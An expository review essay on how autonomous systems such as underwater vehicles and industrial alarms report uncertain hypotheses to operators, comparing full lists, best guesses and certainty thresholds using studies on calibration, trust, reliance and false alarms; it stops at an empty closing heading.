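# How autonomous systems should tell users what they are unsure of: every hypothesis, or only what is certain

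## What a system believes and what it can tell its user

An autonomous underwater vehicle is a robot that surveys the seabed or inspects equipment there with nobody steering it. Suppose one starts to spiral upward halfway through a mission, and its operator, many kilometres away, asks why. The software must answer from incomplete data, since underwater links are limited and often unreliable, as Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues point out in *Explainable Autonomy* (2018). Several explanations fit the readings that have arrived. The vehicle may be coming up for a position fix, because satellite signals do not reach it at depth. It may be moving to a safe depth before it travels to the next site, it may be avoiding an obstacle, or it may have a fault.

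Each of these explanations is a hypothesis, a possible account of the data that the system has not ruled out. In other settings, a hypothesis is a possible future or plan. A car's software may be unable to tell which lane the vehicle ahead is in, and a medical program may find two drugs equally suitable. In all these cases, designers must decide how much of the system's uncertainty to show the person who uses or supervises it, even as machines become more capable. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, observes that a robot may respond fluently to an instruction without making explicit how it interpreted it, which makes a misunderstanding hard to catch.

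### Five ways to report

To compare the options, we can assign invented probabilities to the four explanations: 0.50 for the position fix, 0.35 for the move to safe depth, 0.10 for the obstacle and 0.05 for the fault. The explanations exclude one another, and their probabilities add up to 1. What the operator's screen shows then depends only on the reporting policy.

| Policy | Rule | What the operator reads |
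|---|---|---|
| Full list | Report every live hypothesis, with or without confidence values | "Possible reasons: position fix (50%), move to safe depth (35%), obstacle (10%), fault (5%)." |
| Best guess | Report the likeliest hypothesis alone, however likely it is | "The vehicle is coming up for a position fix." |
| Certain-only report | Report a hypothesis only if its confidence passes a high threshold, here 0.80 | Nothing |
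| Coarse report | Report something less specific that the system is sure of | "The vehicle is ascending on purpose. Exact reason unknown." |
| Abstention | State openly that the system gives no answer | "No reason for the ascent is available." |

The coarse report is more certain because its probability is the sum of the probabilities of the explanations it covers. "On purpose" covers the position fix, the safe depth and the obstacle, so its probability is 0.50 + 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.95. "A routine manoeuvre" is slightly more informative because it covers only the first two explanations, and its probability of 0.85 still passes the threshold. The least specific report, "the vehicle is ascending", has a probability of 1 but gives the operator no new information.

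When a system abstains by displaying "no reason available", the operator knows that no hypothesis passed the threshold. A blank screen could also mean that the link dropped or the question never arrived.

The best guess and the certain-only report are easy to confuse because each shows at most one explanation. Suppose that a minute later the vehicle reaches the start of its survey line and confidence in the position fix rises to 0.90. Both policies now produce the same sentence. Earlier, at 0.50, the best guess was as likely to be wrong as right, and the certain-only report showed nothing. The two policies therefore differ only when the system is uncertain, and those are the cases that matter here.

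Studies often group reporting only what is certain with reporting the best guess, under a label such as "one answer". The vehicle example is based on MIRIAM, a real chat interface for underwater vehicles. In *Explain Yourself*, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) planned to compare a full list, including information the system was unsure of, with a report limited to statements of very high confidence. In the experiment that followed, discussed in the next section, the group that saw a single reason got a best guess instead. They saw whichever reason had the highest confidence at that moment, which in one scenario was only "medium". A result about one of these policies is weak evidence about the other.

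What a policy leaves out can change what the operator should do. Suppose missing a fault is fifty times as bad as checking the vehicle's systems (again, an invented figure). The operator should then check whenever the probability of a fault is above 1/50, or 0.02. At 0.05 they should check, but only the full list with its percentages gives them a reason to. The coarse report discourages a check, because "on purpose" means there is no fault. However, the full list takes up the operator's attention every time it appears, and at least three of its four lines are false.

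### Confidence, calibration and the sources of doubt

Confidence here means the probability that a system assigns to a hypothesis, and uncertainty is high when confidence is low. Neither term implies that the probability is accurate. Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A system is well calibrated at 80% if about 80 of every 100 statements it makes with 80% confidence are true.

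All five policies depend on calibration to some degree. If statements marked 0.90 are right only 70% of the time, a certain-only report with a threshold of 0.80 will include the 30% that are wrong and present them as certain. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work reporting that neural networks are systematically miscalibrated and that language models in particular are overconfident. A well-calibrated system can still be uninformative. If half of all ascents are position fixes, a program that answers "position fix, 50%" every time is perfectly calibrated but gives the user no information about the current ascent.

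A prescribing program can have the same low confidence for two different reasons, and LaRocco and colleagues presented both to 136 clinicians in the United States who prescribe drugs. In one scenario, several drugs are clinically defensible and the evidence does not clearly favour any of them. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the case itself and would remain even with more training data. In the other scenario, patients like this one are rare in the program's training data. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the program's own lack of knowledge. The difference matters for reporting because a list of alternatives is much more informative when they are real options than when the program lacks relevant data, and the clinicians' preferred display changed accordingly.

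*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), a standard introduction, argues that neither kind of uncertainty is absolute, since a change in the model or in the available measurements can turn one into the other. *JUCAL* (2026) similarly notes that measuring an additional feature can reduce uncertainty that looked irreducible. For the underwater vehicle, a position fix and a move to safe depth may look identical in the first seconds of the climb. An additional measurement might tell them apart, though data from any number of past dives would not.

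Epistemic uncertainty is widely defined as the kind that enough data will remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) objects that some of it can be reduced only with data from outside the place where the system works. A thousand more dives in calm water, for instance, may do nothing to reduce the software's uncertainty about a strong current. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) adds that schools of thought disagree about how to classify errors that come from the choice of model. A display that labels uncertainty as epistemic or not therefore depends on a modelling decision that the user cannot see.

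### What studies measure

Researchers use several measures to compare policies. The most direct is decision accuracy, the share of people's decisions that are correct. In driving and similar tasks, a correct decision can come too late, so researchers also record a safety margin, such as the time or distance left before a collision.

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. *Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) takes this three-level definition from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. For the vehicle's operator, the levels would be seeing that the depth is decreasing, understanding that the cause is a position fix, and expecting the survey to resume in a few minutes. The same volume reports that Endsley found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. That count includes only studies that found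 the link, so it can't be used to estimate how often situation awareness fails to predict performance.

Workload is the effort that a task demands of a person. Researchers usually measure it with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire from the 1980s. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, and the score is a weighted average of the six ratings. Extra information can improve a person's awareness but also add to their workload, because they have to read it and may not have time. *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations* (Ellis, Tran and colleagues, 2026) describes operators of remotely operated underwater vehicles as often having too little awareness and too much workload, which reduces safety.

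Trust and reliance are harder to distinguish. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system or letting it do its work. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust a system but lack the time to engage it, or distrust it but have no alternative.

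Over-reliance means following a system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means ignoring it when it is right. How often people agree with the system doesn't measure either error. If a system gives 100 best guesses like the one about the position fix, each with a well-calibrated confidence of 0.50, an operator who accepts them all agrees 100% of the time and is wrong in about 50 cases. An operator who rejects them all avoids those errors but also discards about 50 correct explanations.

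Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure reliance more carefully. Sixteen reported decision accuracy, 13 over-reliance and only 8 under-reliance. In 20 of them, people first decided alone, then saw the system's advice and decided again. The first answer separates people who followed the advice from people who would have said the same thing anyway. Two measures use this first answer. Relative AI reliance is how often people who start out wrong switch to the advice when it is right. Relative self-reliance is how often people who start out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. Most of this evidence is limited because the participants in 20 of the 22 experiments were lay people or crowd workers, whose stakes and skills are very different from a vehicle operator's.

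The last measure is stated preference, which is what people say they want when asked. It is easy to collect and bears on whether anyone will use the system at all, but it does not measure how well people decide.

### Why more trust is not the aim

In June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. *Safety Recommendation* (1997), sent by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to the Coast Guard, gives the investigators' account. Less than an hour after departure, the satellite antenna's cable had separated. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the ship's own speed and heading, and the autopilot stopped correcting for wind and current.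 The central console kept showing the ship on a detailed map, with no perceptible change.

The console showed a best guess and gave no sign that the basis for it had become much worse, although the system contained that information. A second letter, the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the National Marine Electronics Association, explains that the receiver marked its position data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to check the mark. The crew's only warnings were a one-second alarm and some very small characters on the receiver's own screen, in a chart room behind the console.

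The navigation system had been highly reliable, and the NTSB thought this record may have persuaded the officers that they didn't need to check it against a second source. If surveyed on the bridge that afternoon, they would presumably have reported high trust in the system. They then discounted a missing buoy and unexpected lights. The board named their over-reliance as part of the probable cause, along with poor training, poor equipment design and the second officer's failure to act on those cues.

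Too little trust has a price as well. Lee and See mention operators in paper mills who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. The goal is therefore trust calibration, the fit between how far a person trusts a system and how reliable it is. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for measuring this fit while people use a system, writes it as a signed gap:

Δ = H − M

H is an estimate of the person's trust, M is an estimate of the system's trustworthiness, and Δ is the gap between them, H − M. A tolerance τ sets how large a gap is acceptable. The person over-trusts the system if Δ is greater than τ and under-trusts it if Δ is less than −τ. For example, if trust is 0.9, trustworthiness is 0.6 and the tolerance is 0.1, then Δ is 0.3. The person over-trusts the system, and a display that raised trust further would do harm.

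Lee and See use "resolution" to mean how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. An operator who trusts every explanation moderately may be right about the system overall and still not know which explanation to doubt. Confidence reports for each case could help the operator tell, if people use them. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that uncertainty messages should support selective reliance, and warns that hedged wording can make people accept fewer answers overall without helping them tell right ones from wrong ones.

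When a study reports that a display "improved trust", readers need to know whether people felt better about the system, followed it more often, or followed it more often when it was right. Published results do not always make this clear. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes that much research still records trust as a single overall rating, although calibration is about how well trust matches capability, and it changes as people gain experience. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) finds that researchers treat trust calibration and appropriate reliance as separate ideas but measure them in largely the same way, for example by counting how often users follow the system.

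### What users want and what serves them

The research on all five policies covers both what users want to be told and what helps them decide well, and these can differ. The vehicle's operator may prefer a single sentence because it is quick to read, but miss the one ascent in twenty that comes from a fault. Another operator may insist on seeing every hypothesis but, with three vehicles to watch, read none of them properly.

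Users also differ in what they want to know. When *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) asked people what they would need to know to judge whether a robot could do a task reliably, some favoured records of real performance and others favoured estimates. Many wanted facts about the robot itself, such as its strength or its sensors. Gajcin, Jeromela and colleagues (2026), who organised a March 2026 workshop on communicating uncertainty, wrote in *CURE2026* that there was still no consensus on guidelines for doing so, and that users often misread uncertainty when the interface is poor.

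## Every possible reason, or one: completeness and soundness

The researchers who built MIRIAM, the chat interface for underwater vehicles, used two terms from logic, completeness and soundness, to describe full lists and single answers. In logic, a system of deduction is sound if every statement it can derive is true, and complete if it can derive every true statement. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) applied both terms to the explanations that software gives its users. An explanation is sound to the extent that what it says about the system is true ("nothing but the truth"), and complete to the extent that it describes all of the system ("the whole truth"). The system in that paper recommended songs, and the MIRIAM researchers changed the meaning of both terms when they applied them to vehicles.

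### Explaining a song recommendation

The song recommender first searched about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm for the 15 whose listening best matched the participant's favourite artists, and took more artists from those users. Then 100 decision trees, each a chain of tests on features such as tempo and loudness, voted on whether the participant would like a given song.

Seventeen people, none with a background in computer science, listened to up to eight recommended songs and read explanations on paper. To reduce soundness, the researchers replaced the description of the 100 trees with a single simpler tree, or with one test on one feature. To reduce completeness, they left out some of the similar listeners, a chart of the whole process, or the program's certainty about each song. One group got explanations high in both qualities, another got explanations medium in both, and the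 other two groups each got explanations high in one and low in the other.

After each song, participants said why they thought the program had chosen it. The researchers scored their answers from 0 to 10, based on the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones. Three of the four best scores came from the group whose explanations were both sound and complete. People with sound but incomplete explanations had some of the worst scores. Those with complete but heavily simplified explanations were the most positive about whether the explanations were worth the effort of reading, but the three lowest trust ratings also came from this group. One participant in this group could not see why the program kept relying on loudness and ignored everything else. With four or five people in each group and no statistical tests, these patterns are only suggestive.

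We can also learn little about uncertainty from the song study. Only two participants mentioned the program's certainty, once each, and Kulesza and colleagues found no evidence that showing it improved anyone's understanding. Moreover, the study had no rival hypotheses. The program's reasons for choosing a song were on record, and all the parts of a sound explanation were true at once, so a more complete explanation gave participants more true information. But only one of a vehicle's possible reasons for ascending can be true, so a longer list gives the operator more false explanations to weigh. The finding that more complete explanations helped with songs is therefore weak evidence for showing operators every hypothesis.

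### How MIRIAM finds its reasons

*MIRIAM* (Hastie, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, 2018) describes a chat window that runs beside SeeByte's commercial map display. The operator can type questions about the vehicle's plan and progress, and the system also sends messages unprompted, for example when it detects a fault.

An evaluation of the interface showed how hard it is to give users the right amount of information. In *Keep Me in the Loop*, Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues (2018) asked 16 of the map display's developers to follow a simulated mission, and paused it at intervals to ask what was happening. Participants who took their answers from the chat more often got more questions right, with a correlation of 0.72 after controlling for how readily they think in spatial terms. Every participant had the chat, so the study can't show that it caused the better answers. In their comments, three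 people wanted the system to give more detail or accept a wider range of questions, while two thought it sometimes gave too much information.

To let MIRIAM explain behaviour as well as report it, the researchers asked an expert to watch videos of missions and say aloud why the vehicle behaved as it did. They turned this commentary into a decision tree with general reasons in its top layer and details further down. When an operator asks why the vehicle is spiralling up, MIRIAM checks the tree against the mission's current status and history, finds the possible reasons and gives each a confidence value. It labels confidence above 80% as high, from 40% to 80% as medium and below 40% as low. The expert helped choose these limits. Fixed templates then turn the reasons into sentences, because military and energy industry customers prefer predictable wording. In the experiment, the confidence label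 followed each reason in brackets. Users had suggested informally that hedges such as "probably" might reduce confidence in the system.

This method needs no access to the vehicle's control software, so it could explain a deep neural network as easily as a set of rules. However, its explanations come from an expert's interpretation of the vehicle's behaviour, which may not match how the software works. If the expert misunderstood a manoeuvre, MIRIAM could give the wrong reason with high confidence. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues do not report checking the confidence values against how often the reasons were right.

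The labels also carry more information in a list than alone. "Medium" on its own could mean anything from 40% to 80%. But if two reasons exclude each other and both are medium, neither can be above 60%, because together they cannot exceed 100%. An operator who sees only the likelier reason would not know that it has at least a 40% chance of being wrong.

### Three meanings of soundness

In the song study, soundness meant how truthfully an explanation described the system. The workshop paper *Explain Yourself*, by Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, used soundness to mean giving only the reasons that are certain, and completeness to mean giving every possible reason. In the experiment that followed, soundness meant level of detail, so a "high soundness" reason came from the bottom of the decision tree and a "low soundness" reason from its top layer. Completeness meant giving several possible reasons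 instead of one.

The statement "The vehicle is doing a GPS fix (medium confidence)" shows how much these meanings differ. The GPS fix here is the satellite position fix from the earlier example.

| Where the word appears | What soundness means | Is the statement sound? |
|---|---|---|
| Song study (2013) | Truth to how the system works | Yes, if a GPS fix is what the vehicle is really doing |
| Workshop paper (2018) | Very high confidence | No, because confidence is only medium |
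| Experiment (2018) | Level of detail | Low, because it omits the time and purpose of the fix |

The experiment's "high soundness" version added that the fix was taking place at the start of a survey, to improve the quality of the data. This longer statement is true only if the short one is true and the added details are also right, so a "sounder" reason in the experiment's sense is, if anything, less likely to be entirely true. MIRIAM still gave both versions the same "medium" label. "Detailed" and "brief" would be more accurate names for the two versions.

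### The experiment with 21 experts

For the experiment, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues recruited 21 people, including operators and engineers, who worked on software for autonomous underwater vehicles, and split them into three groups of seven. One group saw several detailed reasons, one saw a single detailed reason, and one saw several brief reasons. The researchers did not test a single brief reason because they thought it would omit too much to be useful.

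Everyone watched the same three videos in the same order, each showing a mission on the map display with a chat beside it. In the first, the operator asks why the vehicle is spiralling, and the system answers with medium confidence, then with high confidence when asked again later. The second video is similar, except that the most likely reason changes between the two answers. In the third, the operator asks why the vehicle is not going to a particular target, and the system explains the procedure that prevents it.

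After each video, participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether the explanations had helped them understand how such vehicles work and what the vehicles were doing. They also rated whether the explanations would be worth reading, and answered four questions that made up a satisfaction score. They filled in a trust questionnaire once, at the end. The table gives the average scores.

| Measure | Several detailed reasons | One detailed reason | Several brief reasons |
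|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the vehicles work (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.81 | 5.57 |
| Understanding what they were doing (1–7) | 5.57 | 5.19 | 6.14 |
| Both kinds of understanding combined (1–7) | 5.31 | 5.00 | 5.86 |
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 5.56 | 5.51 | 6.06 |
| Worth reading (1–7) | 5.76 | 5.62 | 6.24 |
| Trust (%) | 76.7 | 68.4 | 72.0 |

Several brief reasons scored highest on every measure except trust, where several detailed reasons scored highest. A single reason scored lowest on every measure. Only the differences in understanding were statistically significant, and there several brief reasons scored higher than both other styles. The researchers concluded that it is best to give several possible reasons briefly.

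The evidence for using few words is stronger than the evidence for giving several reasons. The two groups that saw several reasons differed only in detail, and the brief version was significantly better. Comparing the two detailed versions isolates the effect of the number of reasons. Several reasons scored higher than one, but the difference was not significant. Its p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the number of reasons had no effect, was 0.02. Because the researchers were making three comparisons, they had divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by three, to about 0.0167. Several brief reasons did score significantly higher than one detailed reason, but this could be due to the number of reasons, the shorter wording or both. A group with one brief reason would have helped to separate these effects.

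The result is even weaker because the averages pool 21 ratings per question from only seven people, who each rated three videos. One person's ratings tend to be similar, so the 21 ratings carry less information than ratings from 21 different people would. If the tests treated the ratings as independent, the p-values are too low.

The participants' expertise also makes the ratings harder to interpret. Before the experiment, they rated their understanding of how these vehicles work at 6.2 out of 7 on average. The later question asked whether the explanations had increased that understanding, so an expert who followed everything perfectly but learned nothing new might have given a low rating. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues suggest that the detail may have been redundant for people who already knew so much. Someone new to the job might need to be told what a GPS fix is for.

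The single-reason group's rating for understanding how the vehicles work rose during the experiment and was the highest of the three groups by the end. The researchers infer that giving one reason at a time might suit less urgent situations, because understanding can build up gradually. But everyone saw the same video last, and it was the only one with a "why not" question, which the system answered by explaining a procedure. The rise could therefore come from practice or from the different kind of question.

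### When the likeliest reason changes

In the second video, the single-reason group saw one explanation for the ascent, then a different one when the operator asked again. The other two groups had seen both possibilities from the start. The change affected the single-reason group's ratings of what the vehicle was doing more than the other groups'. The researchers wrote that, to this group, the system seemed to be changing its mind completely.

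A reversal like this can come from an ordinary update. In the invented example of the spiralling vehicle, the position fix had a probability of 0.50, the move to safe depth 0.35, and the other two explanations 0.15 together. Suppose the vehicle now slows down a few metres below the surface, and this is four times as likely if it is moving to safe depth as under any other explanation. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of a move to safe depth is

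(0.35 × 4) ÷ (0.35 × 4 + 0.50 + 0.15) = 1.40 ÷ 2.05 ≈ 0.68

The position fix falls to 0.50 ÷ 2.05, or about 0.24. On a full list with percentages, the operator sees two lines change places. A best-guess display replaces one explanation with another, although the system assigned some probability to both throughout. A certain-only report with a threshold of 0.80 shows nothing before or after the update.

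Best guesses will often change. Even a well-calibrated system will have to withdraw about half of the guesses it gives at 0.50 confidence, if it later learns the truth. Under a certain-only policy with a threshold of 0.80, it should have to withdraw at most about one statement in five, but the operator will wait longer for an explanation.

Chiyah Garcia and colleagues suggest that the system's change of answer may explain why trust was lowest in the single-reason group. This is plausible, but the differences in trust were not significant, and people rated trust only after all three videos. Lower trust might even have been appropriate. The system gave its first answer with only medium confidence and then replaced it, so people had good reason to become more cautious about such answers. The study did not measure whether trust matched the system's reliability.

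It also leaves open whether people were confused because they never saw the alternative or because the answer changed without explanation. There may be a way to keep a single-reason display short and still account for the change. It could show "New data: the vehicle is moving to safe depth. This replaces the earlier explanation." None of the three groups saw a display like this.

We also can't tell from the experiment how well a certain-only policy would have worked. At MIRIAM's own limit of 80%, a certain-only group would have seen no reason when the operator first asked in either of the first two videos, though it would have seen the confirmed reason later in the first video. Such a group might have avoided the confusing reversal, or it might have found the silence worse. The next section describes an experiment with a belt that does test a certain-only policy.

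### Later evidence on length and understanding

Later studies by members of the MIRIAM group have relied on the 2018 result more than they have tested it. For *Enhancing Situation Awareness through Model-Based Explanation Generation*, Gavriilidis, Konstas and colleagues (2024) recruited 21 people from robotics companies and universities. Participants compared template explanations, which gave several reasons in low to medium detail, with text from a language model. They chose the templates 70% of the time and the language model's text 15% of the time, and in most of the remaining cases they liked both equally. When they chose one kind over the other, they picked a template about 82% of the time. Random choice would have produced about two thirds, because each question offered two templates and only one text from the language model. No option gave just one reason, so the result is not evidence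 that people prefer several reasons to one.

Gavriilidis and colleagues also measured situation awareness by asking questions during videos of simulated missions. People answered 76% of the questions correctly with explanations of why the vehicle was acting as it was, 70% when they could ask why it was not doing something else, and 60% when they could ask what would happen if something changed. Guessing would have given 33%. Every group had explanations, so some correct answers may have come from watching the video alone. A thesis on the same kind of robots, *Explainable reasoning for remote autonomous agents*, continues this comparison of explanation types.

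Relying on self-rated understanding looks more worrying after an experiment in which Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023), in *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, measured confidence and accuracy separately. They analysed responses from 238 members of the public who watched videos of a simulated inspection robot failing its mission. Participants chose the cause from several options and rated their confidence, then did both again after reading the robot's explanation.

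Explanations that gave the circumstances, such as a low battery, improved both accuracy and confidence. Another style described the robot's actions in order, saying that it had left its starting point, slowed to a stop and could not continue. People who read this became significantly more confident than a control group, but their accuracy did not improve and if anything fell slightly. A questionnaire that asked only whether the explanation had helped them understand might have made this style look successful. The MIRIAM experiment relied on that kind of question, so we can't tell from its scores whether brief lists improved people's grasp of the mission or only their confidence in it.

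Winikoff (2026) offers some independent support for brevity in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, which studies software that acts on stored beliefs, goals and preferences. If a user asks such an agent why it fetched its own staff card on the way to get coffee, it can list six factors, including that a colleague was out and that it prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If the user asks why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, two factors are enough: it had its own card and preferred to use it.

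In an experiment with 104 people, Winikoff compared full explanations, shorter ones that answered an "instead of" question, and no explanation. The systems were a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. People trusted both systems more with the shorter explanations, by about half a point on a five-point scale. In two of the six situations, people who read the full explanation were less sure that the system had done the right thing than people who read none. People significantly preferred the shorter explanation in two situations and the full one in two others.

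However, all six factors in the coffee example are true. Leaving some out shortens the explanation of a known decision, whereas leaving out a hypothesis about the underwater vehicle could remove the correct answer. These results support describing each possible reason briefly, but not showing fewer reasons.

A chat interface can also keep the first answer short and provide detail on request. In a sample conversation in the workshop paper, the operator learns that the vehicle is performing a GPS fix, asks why, and only then reads about the survey and the quality of its data. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) provides some evidence for this approach, though it studied explanations of an AI system's training data. People who could open the details step by step took in much more information than people who saw summaries, and reported a similar mental load. Showing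 all the details at once did not consistently lead to better critiques than showing a summary. Users still preferred the summaries because they felt comfortable with them, but according to the study, this does not mean that a summary tells them enough.

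## Reporting only what passes a threshold

The argument for reporting only what is certain has three premises. The first is that false reports use up people's attention and trust, so people start to ignore true reports too. The second is that people are bad at weighing weak evidence, so the system should do it for them and pass on only what is nearly certain. The third is that silence does no harm, because a user who hears nothing is no worse off than a user with no system. If all three hold, designers should withhold every hypothesis below some high threshold, but they still have to decide how high to set it.

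### How high the threshold should be

Suppose a report leaves the user better off by an amount B if it is true and worse off by an amount C if it is false, compared with hearing nothing. If the system gives the hypothesis a probability p, and p is well calibrated, the expected value of the report is

pB − (1 − p)C

The report is worth making when this is greater than zero, so when pB is greater than C − pC. Adding pC to both sides and dividing by B + C gives the rule:

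p > C ÷ (B + C)

The threshold therefore depends on how much good a true report does and how much harm a false one does. If a true report does 9 units of good and a false one does 1 unit of harm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (9 + 1) = 0.1, and the system should report even some hypotheses that are probably false. If a true report does 1 unit of good and a false one does 4 units of harm, the threshold is 4 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.8, and the system should wait until it is at least 80% sure.

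The spiralling underwater vehicle from the first section needs both kinds of threshold. Its software assigns a probability of 0.50 to a position fix and 0.05 to a fault. Reporting a position fix does little good even if it is true, because the operator would do nothing differently. If it is false, the operator may stop looking for the real cause. With B = 1 and C = 4, the position fix is well below its threshold of 0.8, and reporting it has an expected value of 0.5 − 2 = −1.5.

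The earlier example assumed that missing the fault is fifty times as bad as checking the vehicle's systems. A false report leads to one unnecessary check, so C = 1. A true report avoids a loss of 50 but still requires a check, so B = 49. The threshold is 1 ÷ 50 = 0.02, and reporting the fault at a probability of 0.05 has an expected value of 2.45 − 0.95 = 1.5. The system should mention the fault and leave out the harmless explanation, even though the harmless explanation is ten times as likely.

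Whether to report a possible fault depends on its probability as well as the stakes. At a probability of 0.05, a false report is 19 times as likely as a true one, so reporting is worthwhile only if the benefit of a true report (B) is more than 19 times the harm of a false one (C). With B = 9 and C = 1, the system should not mention the fault. If it does report a fault at low confidence, it must include that confidence. An operator who reads "possible fault (5%)" can run a quick check, but may abort the mission if the report says only "the vehicle has a fault", which would make C much larger.

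A single threshold of 0.80 for every hypothesis is right only if a false report always does four times as much harm as a true one does good. The strongest reason to raise a threshold is that false reports make users less likely to act on later ones. In weather forecasting, the benefit of a warning depends on how many people act on it, which depends on how many earlier warnings were false alarms. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) modifies the standard comparison of costs and losses to account for this. A simple way to include the effect here is to add an amount D to the harm of each false report, for the damage it does to later ones. If the benefit of a true report (B) is 9, the immediate harm of a false one (C) is 1, and D is 2, the threshold rises from 0.1 to 3 ÷ 12 = 0.25.

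### What false reports cost

Wickens and Colcombe (2007) note in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* that designers usually set alarm thresholds low because they assume a missed fault is worse than a false alarm. Wickens and Colcombe warn that the resulting false alarms can lead operators to ignore the system, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, measured the effect in four experiments with 256 people in all. In the first, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They ordered chemicals, which required mental arithmetic, while an automatic check showed a red or green light for each container of finished product. They could not inspect the container, and had to either send it for rework or let it pass.

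In every group, the check gave a red light for 80% of the faulty containers and 40% of the good ones. The groups differed only in their share of faulty containers, which changed how often an alarm was true. In one group, 5 containers in 100 were faulty. The check caught 4 of those 5 but also gave a red light for 38 of the 95 good ones, so only about one alarm in ten was true. In the other groups, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true.

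By the second block of 100 containers, people whose alarms were true 10% of the time responded to about 16% of alarms, while those whose alarms were true 70% or 90% of the time responded to almost all. Among the 35 participants whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms.

Most of this was sensible. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so responding to an alarm was worth four points more than ignoring it if the alarm was true, and four points less if it was false. B and C were therefore equal, which puts the threshold for responding at 0.5. People who ignored alarms that were true 10% of the time were following the rule, and the three groups with the least reliable alarms also completed more chemical orders. The people who lost points were those who responded to some of these alarms and ignored others, and there were also 16 of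 them. They had no information to tell the true alarms from the false ones.

The same behaviour would be dangerous where a missed fault is fifty times as bad as a needless check, because every alarm is then worth checking even if only 10% are true. The experiment shows how strongly people react to false alarms, but its scoring gave them little reason to react differently.

False alarms led participants to ignore far fewer alarms in the second experiment, where they could check each alarm against other data before deciding. This held even when checking took more effort, although pressure from additional tasks did affect the result. An operator who can look at a camera image can therefore tolerate more false reports than one whose vehicle is out of sight and connected by a poor link.

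### Whether people can use weak evidence

One alternative to a single threshold is a likelihood alarm, which has several grades. It might show a yellow warning when a fault is possible and a red one when it is likely. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared a simple yes/no alarm with three-stage and four-stage alarms. People made the fewest wrong decisions with the four-stage alarm and the most with the yes/no alarm, which suggests that they can weigh weak evidence.

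The same group then tried a yes/no alarm with a higher threshold. In *Do we really need more stages?*, Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) randomly assigned 60 students to one of four alarms in a version of the chemical plant task. Three in ten containers were faulty, and participants again could not check them. The alarms were equally good at telling faulty containers from good ones and differed only in where their thresholds were set. After participants practised with their alarm, the researchers told them how often each of its signals was right.

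| Alarm | How often each signal was true | What most people did |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, low threshold | Alarm 43% | Responded to some alarms and ignored others |
| Yes/no, high threshold | Alarm 69% | Responded to the alarms and to nothing else |
| Three stages | Warning 29%, alarm 88% | Responded to some warnings and nearly all alarms |
| Four stages | Low warning 18%, high warning 50%, alarm 88% | Ignored low warnings and responded to nearly all alarms, with mixed responses to high warnings |

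The high-threshold yes/no alarm gave the best results. By design it missed more faulty containers than the other three alarms, but its users let the fewest through because they responded whenever it went off. People with the low-threshold alarm ignored many true alarms along with the false ones. The four-stage alarm also led to better decisions than the low-threshold one, but the three-stage alarm was not significantly better.

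This is the best experimental support for reporting less, but it is narrower than it looks because participants lost the same two points for a missed fault as for a needless repair. With equal penalties, the right threshold for responding is a 0.5 probability of a fault. Users should ignore a signal that is true 18% of the time and follow one that is true 88% of the time, while either response to a signal that is true half the time is equally good. The high-threshold alarm's cutoff fell between the 18% and 50% signals, so even a perfect user of the four-stage alarm could not have expected to make fewer errors than someone who always obeyed the high-threshold one.

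If a missed fault had been nine times as bad as a needless repair, the threshold would have been 10%, and people should also have responded to the 18% warnings, which users of the high-threshold alarm would not have received. The alarm did well because its designers knew the stakes and had set the threshold to match them. That threshold was also well below certainty, since almost a third of the alarms were false.

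People did use the grades, though less finely than the designers intended. Of the 14 people with the four-stage alarm, 10 ignored most of the low warnings, treating them like green lights, and half responded to nearly all the high warnings, treating them like alarms. They had reduced four stages to two and divided them sensibly, so the premise that people can't weigh weak evidence is too strong. People seem able to sort a few grades of evidence into "act" and "don't act", but many respond inconsistently when a single signal is true about half the time.

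Zirk and colleagues doubt that many designers will adopt the high threshold, because designers could be held responsible for a fault their alarm did not signal. They consider it more workable in medicine, where a patient's condition tends to change gradually, so a high threshold may delay the alarm rather than prevent it.

### Playing down what is uncertain

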